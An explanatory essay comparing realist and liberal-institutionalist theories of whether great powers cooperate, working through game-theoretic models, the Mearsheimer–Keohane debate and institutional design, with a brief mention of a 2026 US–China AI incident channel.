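# Realism and liberal institutionalism on whether powerful states cooperate for the common good, and what each implies for governing AI

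## What the two schools disagree about

Realism and liberal institutionalism are two theories of how states deal with one another. Realists hold that powerful states pursue their own power, security and wealth, and cooperate only where that serves those ends. Liberal institutionalists assume that states are just as self-interested, but hold that repeated dealings, better information and common rules can still lead them to cooperate and to keep cooperating. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. A realist can explain the channel as self-interest, since each government gets a warning of the other's accidents and gives up almost nothing for it, while an institutionalist can see it as a first step that gets two rivals used to exchanging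 information.

### The terms

Both schools begin from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above states can enforce the agreements they make, rather than chaos. The American realist John Mearsheimer writes in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that anarchy "has nothing to do with conflict" and describes only how the system is ordered. Unlike a householder who can take a cheating builder to court, a government whose treaty partner cheats has only its own means and whatever help its friends choose to give.

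A great power is one of the few states strong enough, especially militarily, to hold its own against any other. Which states qualify is a matter of judgement. According to India's World, Mearsheimer now counts three: the United States, China and Russia.

An institution is a lasting set of rules that states accept on some matter, with or without an organisation to run it. Older writers often call this a "regime". Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, the founding book of liberal institutionalism, uses a four-part definition: principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures. In the arrangements against the spread of nuclear weapons, the principle is that the spread is dangerous, and the norm is that members should do nothing to help it. The rules specify what each member may and may not do, and the procedures settle how members apply and change the rules. Keohane and Mearsheimer agree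 that states choose whether to obey, so even an institution with a headquarters, a staff and a budget is not a world government. Mearsheimer also warns against defining the word so widely that it covers every regular pattern of behaviour between states, because war would then count as an institution and the claim that institutions matter would be empty.

A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that does not shrink as more people enjoy it. An intact ozone layer is a standard example. It shields countries that keep making ozone-destroying chemicals as well as those that stop, so every government has some reason to let others bear the cost.

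Cooperation is the most confusing term, because in ordinary speech it suggests friendliness. Keohane distinguishes it from harmony, in which the policies each government chooses without regard for others happen to help the others get what they want, so nobody needs to do anything. Harmony is rare between states. Without it, governments may try to adjust their policies to one another's aims, and they cooperate if those adjustments make the policies more compatible. If they don't try, or they fail, the result is discord, in which each government sees the others' policies as obstacles and blames those governments for them.

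Trade between friendly countries shows why the distinction is useful. Every country gains overall, but harmony does not follow, because imports hurt particular industries. Governments protect those industries, which pushes the cost onto foreigners, and the governments then have to bargain to resolve the conflict. Cooperation in this sense grows out of conflict. It can involve threats as well as promises, the parties need not gain equally, and one dominant state may lead it. Keohane chose the definition partly because he hoped realists would take cooperation seriously, and it contains nothing a realist has to reject.

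### Three meanings of the common good

"Acting for the common good" also has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest, states do it whenever they strike a bargain that leaves all the parties better off, as two countries may when they cut tariffs on each other's goods. But such a bargain can harm others. Mearsheimer's examples of cooperation include Germany and the Soviet Union joining forces against Poland in 1939, which benefited both of them at Poland's expense.

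When a state helps to provide a public good, countries that took no part in the deal benefit too. Helping can still serve the state's own interest. A large country may gain so much from an intact ozone layer that protecting it would be worthwhile even if several others did nothing.

Sacrifice is different because a state accepts a net loss, in wealth, power or the lives of its soldiers, so that others can gain.

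Liberal institutionalists claim that self-interested states can achieve shared gains and provide public goods. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, treat states as "rational egoists" and expect cooperation only where states have significant interests in common. Mearsheimer, their opponent, describes their position the same way. He thinks two other schools do require altruism: collective security, whose supporters want all states to join automatically against any aggressor, and critical theory, whose supporters hope to change how states behave by changing how people think and talk about world politics. Keohane's *After Hegemony* includes a chapter that considers whether some regimes rest on values beyond self-interest, but the book's main argument does not depend on such values.

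Both schools treat states as selfish, but they disagree about how much institutions change what selfish states do. Mearsheimer thinks they change very little. In his account, the strongest states write the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power, so the rules reflect that power and have "minimal influence" of their own. Two worries hold back cooperation: that the other side will cheat, and that it will gain more from the deal (the problem of relative gains). Keohane and Martin accept that power and interests shape institutions, but they argue that among states with the same power and interests, it still matters whether an institution exists.

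Both schools have applied their arguments to NATO. Mearsheimer grants that the alliance played a role in preventing a third world war, but he credits the balance of power between the two superpowers and sees NATO as a manifestation of it. Keohane and Martin reply that institutions make a difference together with power, and that they never supposed NATO could have kept the peace regardless of conditions. Settling the question would require observing the same Cold War without the alliance, and the impossibility of doing so is probably a large part of why the argument has lasted so long.

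### Two games

Theorists of both schools use simple games to study why states might fail to cooperate when both would gain from it. In the two games that matter most here, two states each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. To defect is to break the arrangement or stay out of it for one's own advantage. The numbers below show what one state gets; higher is better.

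| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3 (reward) | 5 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 5 (temptation) | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 (punishment) | 1 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 (sucker's payoff) | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other state cooperates, a state gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two rational states both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Two rivals that promise to stop building a weapon are in roughly this position when neither can inspect the other's factories. Each would like the ban to hold, but would like even more to be the only one with the weapon.

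The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. The version above swaps the top two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so a state now does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate (5 against 3), and by defecting if it expects the other to defect (1 against 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Two armies are often in this position during a crisis that neither government wants to turn into a war. Each would prefer that both stand down, but will mobilise if it thinks the other is about to.

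The trust required in the stag hunt depends on how much a state loses by cooperating alone. Let *p* be the probability that the other state cooperates. Cooperating then brings 5*p* on average, and defecting brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is better even if *p* is only slightly above one third. But if a state that cooperates alone stands to lose a war, and we put that outcome at −10 instead of 0, *p* must be above 11/13, or about 85 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how Mearsheimer can say that states merely want to survive and still expect so little trust between them. In his account, no state can be certain of another's intentions, and a state that misjudges them may not survive.

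The two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, reliable news of the other side's plans may be enough, because a state that is sure of its partner has no reason to defect. Keohane makes a related point with Romeo and Juliet, who want exactly the same thing and die because a friar fails to deliver a message. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such news doesn't help, because a state that is sure its partner will cooperate can defect and get the 5. Either the payoffs have to change or the two states have to meet repeatedly, so that a state that cheats is worse off in later rounds.

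Keohane and Martin add that cooperation can fail for a reason other than cheating. States may all want a deal but be unable to agree on which one, because each possible deal is better for some of them than for others. An institution may help by making one option stand out, though a powerful state can also impose the one it prefers.

### How the argument developed

Textbooks usually trace the disagreement to 1939, when the British scholar E. H. Carr published *The Twenty Years' Crisis*. Carr attacked interwar internationalists, including Norman Angell, Alfred Zimmern and Arnold Toynbee, as "utopians" who overlooked power and put too much faith in law, morality and the League of Nations. In the standard account, this was the "first great debate" of international relations, between realists and idealists, and it ended when the Second World War proved the realists right and idealism collapsed.

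Historians doubt most of this. Wilson (1998), in *The myth of the 'First Great Debate'*, examined the responses to Carr's book and found that praise for its brilliance was common but almost always followed by severe criticism. Hans Morgenthau, later one of the most influential realists, was among the critics. Wilson found no sign that Carr ever replied, and no self-conscious idealist school. "Idealism" was Carr's device for lumping together things he disliked, "a realist category of abuse". *Where are we now in the debate about the first great debate?* (Wilson, 2012) reports Brian Schmidt's finding that interwar scholars accepted that states were self-interested and did not support the League uncritically. Vigneswaran and Quirk, in *International relations' first great debate*, trace the legend's rise to the period between the 1950s and the 1980s.

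The historian Andreas Osiander thinks the debate deserves its name, because the interwar writers were already arguing against the outlook that later became realism. Wilson replies that this confuses a perennial argument about international politics with an exchange between two schools. On either view, the story of hard-headed realists against well-meaning dreamers describes the interwar years poorly, and the period that followed even less accurately.

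The modern dispute starts with Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Morgenthau had traced the struggle between states to a will to power, but Waltz assumed only that states want to survive. Because they have no higher authority to call on, they live in what Waltz called a "self-help" system, and that situation leads them to compete whatever their leaders are like.

Five years later, Keohane started from the same assumptions of egoism and anarchy but reached a different conclusion. The United States had built the postwar arrangements for trade and money as a hegemon, a single dominant state, and by the early 1980s its lead had shrunk. Keohane argued that the arrangements need not decay with that lead, because it takes less to maintain a regime than to create one.

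After the Cold War the dispute moved to security. Western governments wanted to build peace in Europe on institutions, and Bill Clinton had declared in 1992 that the calculus of pure power politics "simply does not compute". Mearsheimer's article in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1994–95 attacked that whole approach. Keohane and Martin replied the next summer by quoting two of his forecasts from 1990, that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. The criticism was fair, since both organisations were taking in new members, although an organisation can grow without changing how its members behave. Keohane and Martin also asked a question that is harder for a realist to answer, which is why major governments put so much money and reputation into institutions if they do as little as realists claim. Mearsheimer's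 explanation was that American policymakers dislike realism and find the rival theory more congenial. Ruggie, who also took part in the exchange, pointed out that American leaders after 1945 had pursued institutional aims alongside the balance of power.

By the end of the debate, each side claimed to have absorbed the other. Keohane and Martin said that their theory specifies the conditions under which realist propositions hold, which makes realism a special case of it. Mearsheimer replied that a theory in which institutions work only together with power had been "swallowed up" by realism, and Logan quotes him with approval in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the polemics suggest, and much of it is empirical, about how often and how much institutions change what powerful states do.

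Constructivists, the best known of whom is Alexander Wendt, object to taking what states want as given. They argue that ideas can change what a state wants and whom it sees as an enemy. Keohane and Martin thought many institutionalists would accept a number of Wendt's arguments, and Keohane had already called self-interest "elastic and largely subjective".

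## The realist case: powerful states put their own power and security first

Constructivists think states' interests can change. If they are right, a theory that treats those interests as fixed seems weak. Waltz and Mearsheimer reduce this problem by assuming little more than that states want to survive, so their case depends on whether wanting to survive under anarchy leads states to compete.

### From survival to competition

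Mearsheimer starts his 1994 article from five premises. First, the international system is anarchic. Second, every state has some means of hurting the others. Third, no state can be certain what another intends. Fourth, each state's most basic aim is survival, which includes keeping its sovereignty. Fifth, states think strategically about how to survive but sometimes miscalculate, because rivals have reasons to hide their strength and aims.

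Mearsheimer points out that the premises make states compete only in combination. A state would have little need to arm if it could call on a world police force, however hostile its neighbours were, or if those neighbours had no way to hurt it. If it knew what its neighbours intended, it would need to arm only against the hostile ones. Without any of these reassurances, even a state that wants only to be left alone has reason to prepare for war.

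Mearsheimer expects such states to fear each other, even after long friendship. Britain and France had been close allies of West Germany for decades, yet both began thinking about the dangers of a united Germany as soon as reunification came. He also expects states to rely on themselves. They form alliances, but an ally may later become an enemy, and a state that accepts a loss now in the hope of a later gain may not survive long enough to receive it. Finally, he expects states to seek more power than others have, since the strongest state is the hardest to attack. Ideally, a state would be a hegemon, because its survival would then be almost certain.

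In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz reaches self-help by a slightly different route, comparing states to firms in a market. Firms that ignore profit tend to go bankrupt, so the survivors behave much as if they all sought profit. Similarly, states that neglect their defence suffer for it, and others learn to copy the successful ones, so the theory can hold even if some governments are not rational. When one state grows threateningly strong, others build up their own forces or ally against it, which usually produces a balance of power even if no state intended one.

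Waltz also gives two reasons why states hold back from deals that would benefit them: the partner may gain more, and the state may come to depend on others for things it can't do without. Joseph Grieco later made the first worry the centre of his theory. Because of these fears, the common good is a poor guide to what governments will do. Waltz discusses worldwide problems such as pollution and the spread of nuclear weapons, and thinks that understanding the danger doesn't solve them. He compares states to depositors during a bank run. Each may know that the bank will fail only if everyone rushes to withdraw, but a depositor who expects the others to rush does best to withdraw first.

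Waltz makes one exception, for the largest states, which have so much at stake in the system that they may act for its sake, even if they contribute more than their share. He still considers this self-interest, since a very large state cannot easily escape the effects of a worldwide disaster.

### How much power is enough?

Morgenthau's view that a will to power drives the struggle between states belongs to an older, classical realism. Many classical realists looked back to the Greek historian Thucydides and his account of Melos, a small neutral island that Athens ordered to submit in 416 BC, during its long conflict with Sparta. The Melians appealed to justice and to Athens' own interest, warning that an attack on one neutral would turn the others into enemies. The Athenian envoys replied that justice counts only between equals in strength, and that their subjects would take mercy for weakness.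 Melos refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Thucydides turns next to the Athenian invasion of Sicily, which ended in disaster, so he may have meant the dialogue as a warning about the envoys' reasoning rather than an endorsement.

Morgenthau's *Politics Among Nations* (1948) gave this classical realism its modern form. He held that statesmen think in terms of "interest defined as power". He also judged leaders by this standard, since one who weighs power soberly will avoid crusades that the country cannot sustain. Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), objects that Morgenthau treats power as an end in itself. For Waltz, power is a means to security, and a state can have too little of it, which invites attack, or too much, which frightens other states into arming and uniting.

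Defensive realists expect states to stop once they have enough power to be safe. Mearsheimer, who calls his view offensive realism, argues that a state can never be sure how much power is enough, especially when it has to think decades ahead, so it should take more whenever the downsides are acceptable. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that oceans make it nearly impossible to dominate the whole world, so a great power aims to dominate its own region and stop any rival from dominating another.

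Defensive realists can point to Napoleonic France, imperial Germany and Nazi Germany, all of which tried to dominate Europe and provoked coalitions that defeated them. Mearsheimer's best counterexample is the United States, which came to dominate its hemisphere and has been unusually safe since. The United States had no strong neighbours to unite against it, but in regions where a state seeking dominance has several, the record seems to favour the defensive realists.

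### The security dilemma

Other realists question the step from uncertainty to distrust more than any other. As in the stag hunt, how much caution makes sense depends on the odds and on how harmful a mistake would be, so uncertainty alone is no reason to assume the worst.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines when the security dilemma is severe. The dilemma arises because many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. But Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that the two fleets were not equivalent, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British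 naval victory would let Britain conquer Germany. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked how much their own navy threatened Germany.

Even governments that are satisfied with what they have cannot bind their successors to stay satisfied. They may also expand to protect what they hold. Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, complained that every few years he found a new area Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

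The dilemma is worst for states that could not survive a mistake. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate small wars on the Continent and wait to act until it was clear who the aggressor was. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, might have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. American officials debating whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb also disagreed about whether their country could survive a mistake. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

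Jervis then adds two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. He suggests measuring it by the amount, *r*, that a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces able to attack. If two states each have a single kind of force, which can both attack and defend, each is safe if it spends at least *r* times as much as the other. Both can be safe at once only if *r* is no more than 1. If *r* is higher, one state can be safe only if the other is not, even if neither wants to attack.

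The other variable is whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. Together the two variables give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking and defending forces look alike | The most dangerous case. States need forces that threaten others, and nobody can tell why a rival is arming. | The dilemma remains, but states can often be safe at the same time. |
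| They look different | Peaceful states can show what they are, and they get some warning of aggression, but aggression may still pay. | The safest case. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

Geography and technology decide which situation states face, although beliefs matter too. In 1914, European generals expected to win quickly by attacking first, but the result was trench warfare. Jervis counts nuclear weapons as favouring defence even though neither superpower could protect its cities. Each could still destroy the other after suffering an attack, so neither could gain by striking first.

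Charles Glaser used these ideas against the pessimists in *Realists as Optimists*, which followed Mearsheimer's article in the same issue of *International Security*. Glaser accepts self-help but argues that cooperation is sometimes the best form of it, because competing has risks that the pessimists leave out. A state may lose an arms race. Even if it keeps up, it may end up with weapons that make both sides quicker to attack, or with a rival so frightened that it becomes more dangerous. An agreement to limit weapons can therefore leave a state safer than an arms race would, even if it trusts its rival no more than before.

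Cooperation can also reveal something about a rival's motives. In an invented example, a rival is as likely to be hostile as peaceful, and 90 per cent of peaceful governments but only 30 per cent of hostile ones would accept a proposed limit on offensive weapons. If the rival accepts, the chance that it is peaceful rises from 50 to 75 per cent; if it refuses, the chance falls to 12.5 per cent. This difference is why Glaser wants offers that a hostile state would lose a lot by accepting, since an offer that every government would accept reveals nothing.

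Mearsheimer would answer that military deals are especially dangerous, because a state that cheats may gain enough of a lead to defeat its partner decisively. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further and rejects the offence-defence approach. He argues that great powers are always in the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Even if he is right, much of Jervis's argument could still hold. The intensity of competition can vary a great deal even when states always compete, and anarchy cannot explain that variation because it is constant.

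### Cooperation on realist terms

Realists accept that states often cooperate. Alliances are the simplest case, because a common enemy gives each member a selfish reason to help the others. Mearsheimer adds that rivals can also make deals, provided the terms roughly match the distribution of power and cheating is not too great a worry. He doubts that such deals do much to change the underlying competition for power and security. The European great powers cooperated a good deal in the forty years before 1914 and still went to war.

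Cooperation that also benefits outsiders is harder to explain. The economist Charles Kindleberger, who was not a realist, gave realists one of their main ideas about it in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. To do that, a country had to keep its market open to other countries' unsold goods, go on lending abroad in bad times, and supply cash in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but no longer could, and the United States was unwilling to take over even though it had the means.

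Larger countries have more reason to pay for benefits that everyone shares. Suppose that keeping the sea lanes safe costs 10 and brings benefits worth 100, which countries receive in proportion to their share of the world economy. A country with a 30 per cent share receives 30, so it gains 20 even if it pays the whole bill. A country with a 5 per cent share would receive only 5, so it will wait for someone else to pay. If the leading country's share falls below 10 per cent, no country has a reason to pay alone.

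This is the core of hegemonic stability theory. Kindleberger tended to describe the leader's role as a responsibility, whereas Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argued that a hegemon supplies security and enforces property rights because it profits from the resulting order, and that it makes others contribute where it can. The profits do not last, because dominance grows more expensive and rivals adopt the leader's technology, until the leader can no longer afford its position. Gilpin thought that the resulting contests for dominance had usually ended in a great war. The theory fits the interwar depression well, but very few hegemons have existed, so there are few cases to test it against. Keohane also challenges it directly, arguing that institutions can outlast the power that built them.

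States that would all gain from cooperating still have to settle on one of the possible deals. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals from which no party can do better unless another does worse. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that institutionalists had concentrated on how states reach this frontier and paid too little attention to the quarrel over which point on it to choose. A powerful state can decide who takes part in the talks, set the order of moves, or change the payoffs with threats and rewards. Poorer countries objected to satellites photographing their territory without permission, but they had little leverage because the states with satellites didn't need their help. They did better over radio frequencies, because any country could disrupt its neighbours' signals and each had a vote in the International Telecommunication Union, which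 makes the rules. Power therefore explains much of the outcome, but it isn't always military and can come partly from an institution's voting rules.

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) describes how states may join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than they were before it existed. Suppose a country values the original situation at 5. Its larger neighbours then form a trading bloc, which makes staying outside worth only 2 and joining worth 3. The country joins and ends up 2 worse off than it began, because its neighbours' ability to go ahead without it removed the option it liked best. An observer who sees it sign freely may still conclude that it gained. Gruber argues that Mexico entered the North American Free Trade Agreement partly for this reason, after the United States and Canada had already made a trade agreement. His argument is hard to confirm because it depends on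 what Mexican leaders would have preferred without that earlier agreement, and their public enthusiasm for joining doesn't settle the matter.

Carr had explained long before why the states that write the rules describe them as good for everyone. Nineteenth-century Britain preached free trade as a benefit to all nations when its own industries had the least to fear from foreign competition. Carr called economic *laissez-faire* "the paradise of the economically strong". He thought the victors of 1918 similarly treated peace as a universal interest when it also preserved their gains. In his view, dominant groups sincerely confuse their own interest with the community's, and the confusion contains some truth, since other countries would also suffer if the dominant one collapsed. He also thought that exposing such claims was not enough, because pure realism gives people no goal to work for.

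### American institution-building after 1945

The United States after 1945 is a difficult case for realists. Ruggie (1995), in *The False Premise of Realism*, argues that American leaders built institutions against realist advice. In 1944 the diplomat George Kennan, who soon became a celebrated realist, urged Washington to drop the plans for the United Nations, and his superiors ignored him. When Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, President Eisenhower worked through the United Nations to stop his allies. Morgenthau thought the United States had a vital interest in the allies' quick success. The crisis instead led to a UN force of 6,000 soldiers, which supervised the ceasefire and became a model for later peacekeeping.

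NATO's form also fits poorly with realism. President Truman could have given separate guarantees to particular countries, and Kennan wanted any commitments to be specific and limited in time. Truman instead chose a single promise that covered every member equally. The United States also encouraged Western Europe to unite, although a realist would normally warn against helping allies become strong enough to compete.

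Realists can reply that all of this helped to contain the Soviet Union. Ruggie grants that neither NATO nor American support for European unity would have happened without the Soviet threat. Realists can add that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons protected the advantage of states that already had them, and that Eisenhower had reason to fear that the Suez attack would push Arab governments towards Moscow. Ruggie answers that realists can always rationalise such decisions afterwards, but he knows of no realist argument that anticipated or recommended them.

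The objection is stronger against realist advice than against realist theory. Even if Kennan was wrong about what served American interests and Eisenhower was right, both were pursuing those interests. Ruggie's explanation is partly geographical. The United States was far from most crises and tended to see each one as none of its business until too late, so its leaders wanted institutions that would involve it sooner. This was also self-interest, but of a kind realists had trouble recognising in advance, and it gave institutions a real part in the outcome. Keohane and Martin's question of why states would invest so much in institutions that do nothing is especially relevant here.

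### Whether realism can be wrong

Ruggie's complaint is part of a broader one, that realists can explain any outcome once they know it. If states resist a strong power, realists can say they are balancing against it, and if states join it, that they are seeking safety. If two rivals sign a treaty, realists can say it must have suited them both.

Waltz defended his theory as an explanation of broad patterns rather than the choices of particular governments, much as an economist can expect competition to lower prices without knowing what one firm will do. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that realism would become obsolete only if the international system itself changed, not just its weapons or the number of great powers. He expected other states to balance against the United States eventually, but admitted that his theory could not predict when. That makes the forecast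 hard to refute, though China's military rise has made it look better than it did in 2000.

Mearsheimer has been more willing to say where realism does not apply. He argues (2019) that a state can pursue "liberal hegemony", the attempt to spread liberal democracy and build an open economic order under its leadership, only when it has no rival great power. This helps explain American policy after the Cold War, but not the decisions Ruggie describes. The United States faced the Soviet Union at the time of those decisions, and on Mearsheimer's account a state with a great-power rival has little choice but to act as a realist would.

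Mearsheimer's fullest recent statement is *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), which describes great-power competition since 1800 and forecasts the next fifty years. As India's World summarises it, he divides the years since 1800 by the number of great powers: several until 1945, two during the Cold War, one from 1992 to 2016, and several again since 2017. The first period produced nine great-power wars. During the Cold War, the two superpowers competed intensely but never fought each other directly. The theory therefore allows the danger of war to vary, even though the competition never stops.

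The article also describes how the United States lost its position as the only great power. Washington helped China grow rich by drawing it into the world economy, expecting it to become a liberal democracy, but China turned much of the new wealth into military strength. By Mearsheimer's account, the most powerful state in the world acted against realist advice for about two decades and helped create its main rival. Realism here is partly a warning about what happens to states that ignore it, and the warning can be right even if governments ignore it for a long time.

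Mearsheimer does make some predictions. He expects the United States, China and Russia to remain the only great powers until 2076, with India a possible but doubtful fourth. He does not expect China to overtake the United States, but he thinks at least one major crisis between the two is likely in that time. He also concedes an anomaly, which is that Russia and the United States should have strong reasons to work together against China, yet Russia has sided with China. He blames this largely on NATO's expansion towards Ukraine. His explanation may be right, but it relies on the United States having followed a policy that, according to his theory, it should have avoided.

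Mearsheimer says that institutions containing all three great powers are becoming harder to run, and that the United States and China are each building a "bounded order", a set of institutions for their own side. He would therefore expect states to cooperate most within each bloc, where the members share a rival, and the two blocs to cooperate with each other only on narrower matters.

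## The liberal-institutionalist case: self-interested states can be brought to cooperate

Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* to show that realists' pessimism about cooperation doesn't follow from their own assumptions. States can overcome their suspicions to ally against a common enemy, and he saw no reason why other shared interests couldn't also lead them to cooperate. A failure to cooperate also doesn't prove that the states had nothing to gain from it. The Austrian, German and Russian empires went to war in 1914 and disappeared as a result, so it would be strange to conclude that the war was in their interests.

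### Why meeting again matters

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two rational states both defect. Suppose instead that they face the same choice every year, with no known last year, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Whether this strategy keeps them cooperating depends on how much they value the future, measured by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 next year is worth δ today, a payoff of 1 the year after is worth δ², and so on.

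Let T be the temptation payoff, R the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment of mutual defection. A state that keeps cooperating gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

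With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so δ must be at least 0.5. The sucker's payoff of 0 does not appear in the formula because a state that cheats on a cooperating partner never receives it. The cheating state gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every year after that. If δ is 0.5, those later losses are worth 2 today, and the state is indifferent between cheating and cooperating. If δ is 0.9, they are worth 18, so the state is better off cooperating. If δ is 0.3, they are worth less than 1, so it is better off cheating.

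Political scientists call the weight of these later rounds the "shadow of the future". It depends on how patient the states are and whether they expect to keep dealing with each other. A government that values next year at 90 per cent of this year, but sees only an 80 per cent chance that the arrangement will still matter by then, has a δ of 0.72. A leader who expects to lose office soon will often have a lower δ. Regular meetings can raise δ, and splitting a large deal into small steps reduces the temptation to cheat at each step.

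Slow detection has a similar effect to impatience. If a state can cheat for five years before its partner notices, it collects the temptation payoff five times, and δ has to be at least 0.87 instead of 0.5. This is one reason inspections can matter even if the inspectors punish nobody.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection remains stable in the repeated game, since a state that expects its partner to defect forever should do the same. Cooperation also unravels if both states know which round is the last. Each would defect in that round, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Keohane doubts that real governments reason this way, and they rarely know when their dealings will end. Most importantly for realists, the calculation assumes that the victim of cheating survives to retaliate, so no value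 of δ will deter a state that can win everything by cheating once.

### Reciprocity among a few states, and among many

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a milder rule than defecting for ever after one offence. This rule, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Around 1980 he invited researchers to enter computer programs in two prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and tit for tat, the simplest entry, won both. It won by earning steady rewards with many partners, although it never outscored its opponent in a match because it never defects first.

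Milder punishment sustains cooperation only if states are more patient. Against tit for tat, a state can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and then return to cooperation. It gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which leaves it better off if δ is below two thirds. Axelrod also showed that cooperation can spread among egoists, even without friendship, if enough of them start out willing to reciprocate. In quiet sectors of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German units that faced each other for weeks often held their fire as long as the other side did, until senior commanders ordered raids that broke the pattern.

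Poor information is more damaging. If one tit-for-tat player mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it retaliates, its partner retaliates in turn, and the two can keep punishing each other. A more forgiving player avoids this, but a partner that notices the forgiveness may exploit it.

Reciprocity is weaker in large groups because retaliation is hard to aim. A country that resumes polluting to punish one cheat also harms every country that kept its word. Each member may also think its own contribution is too small to affect what the others do. The economist Mancur Olson concluded that large groups will usually provide too little of any public good, even when all their members want it.

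Keohane replied that the number of states that matter is often small. About 150 states took part in global negotiations when he wrote, but many played no significant role, and seven leaders attended the main economic summits. A few governments that watch each other closely can act much like players in a repeated game. States can also reserve some of the benefits for members. Only members can borrow from the International Monetary Fund, for example, though outsiders may also gain if the Fund prevents a debt crisis. The reply works better for trade and lending, where members can exclude others, than for the ozone layer, where they can't.

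### What institutions add

Keohane borrowed his explanation of what institutions do from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. A seller may know that a car is good, but the buyer can't tell and will pay only a price that allows for the risk of a bad one. The seller may then keep the car, even though both would have gained from a sale at a fair price. A dealer with a reputation to protect can make the sale possible. Governments face a similar problem when they can't tell reliable partners from unreliable ones, and Keohane argued that they create institutions partly to overcome it.

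First, institutions make bargaining easier. Without common rules, governments would have to check each new agreement against every other agreement on the same subject. Common rules give them a single standard to check against, and a regular forum saves them from settling who attends and how to proceed each time. Keohane therefore expected more demand for institutions in areas such as trade, where many issues affect one another, than in areas where a single agreement can stand alone.

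Institutions also inform members about what the others are doing, and they define cheating. A government that raises a tariff may call it a routine adjustment while its trading partner calls it a betrayal. If both have already agreed on a maximum rate, the dispute is much narrower. A clear definition also makes it easier for several states to agree on when to retaliate, and reduces the risk of a feud over a misunderstanding.

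Institutions let states link separate issues, which gives them more to bargain with and more ways to punish each other. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain wanted its partners in the European Community to impose economic sanctions. Lisa Martin found that the Community mattered mainly because it let members link sanctions to their dispute over budget contributions. Mearsheimer objected that fear of cheating had not been the obstacle. Keohane and Martin replied that members had also feared that others would profit from continued trade with Argentina, and had used the Community to reduce that fear. They added that, outside the Community, Japan at first refused to impose sanctions and American support came only after fighting had begun. The contrast supports their view, although Britain's neighbours also had closer ties to it than Japan did for reasons besides the Community.

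Finally, institutions make a state's reputation more valuable. If a government breaks a rule in a forum it uses every year, other states may be less willing to trust its next promise, including states it did not cheat. This gives even a powerful state some reason to keep an inconvenient agreement if it expects to need other agreements later.

None of these functions requires generosity or guarantees a good result for the world. Keohane stressed that some institutions, such as cartels and alliances, exist to disadvantage outsiders. Members also may not have joined freely in the ordinary sense. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its own hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for trade and money. Keohane thought the resulting arrangements benefited everyone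 economically, at least by liberal standards, but some in Britain accepted them only as a necessary burden. This is close to Gruber's account of Mexico, and it means that showing an institution is useful to its members doesn't show that it serves the common good.

### Why institutions take different forms

If institutions exist to solve problems, different problems should produce different designs. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal developed this idea in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They compared institutions by who may join, how many issues they cover, how much they delegate to a central body, how much control each member keeps, and how easily members can adjust the terms. The table lists their main expectations.

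| Problem | Design that states are likely to choose |
| --- | --- |
| Strong temptation to cheat | Restricted membership, more issues in the package, a stronger central body |
| Disagreement over who gains most | Wider membership, more issues to trade against each other, adjustable terms |
| Many participants | More issues, a stronger central body, less control for each member, less adjustable terms |
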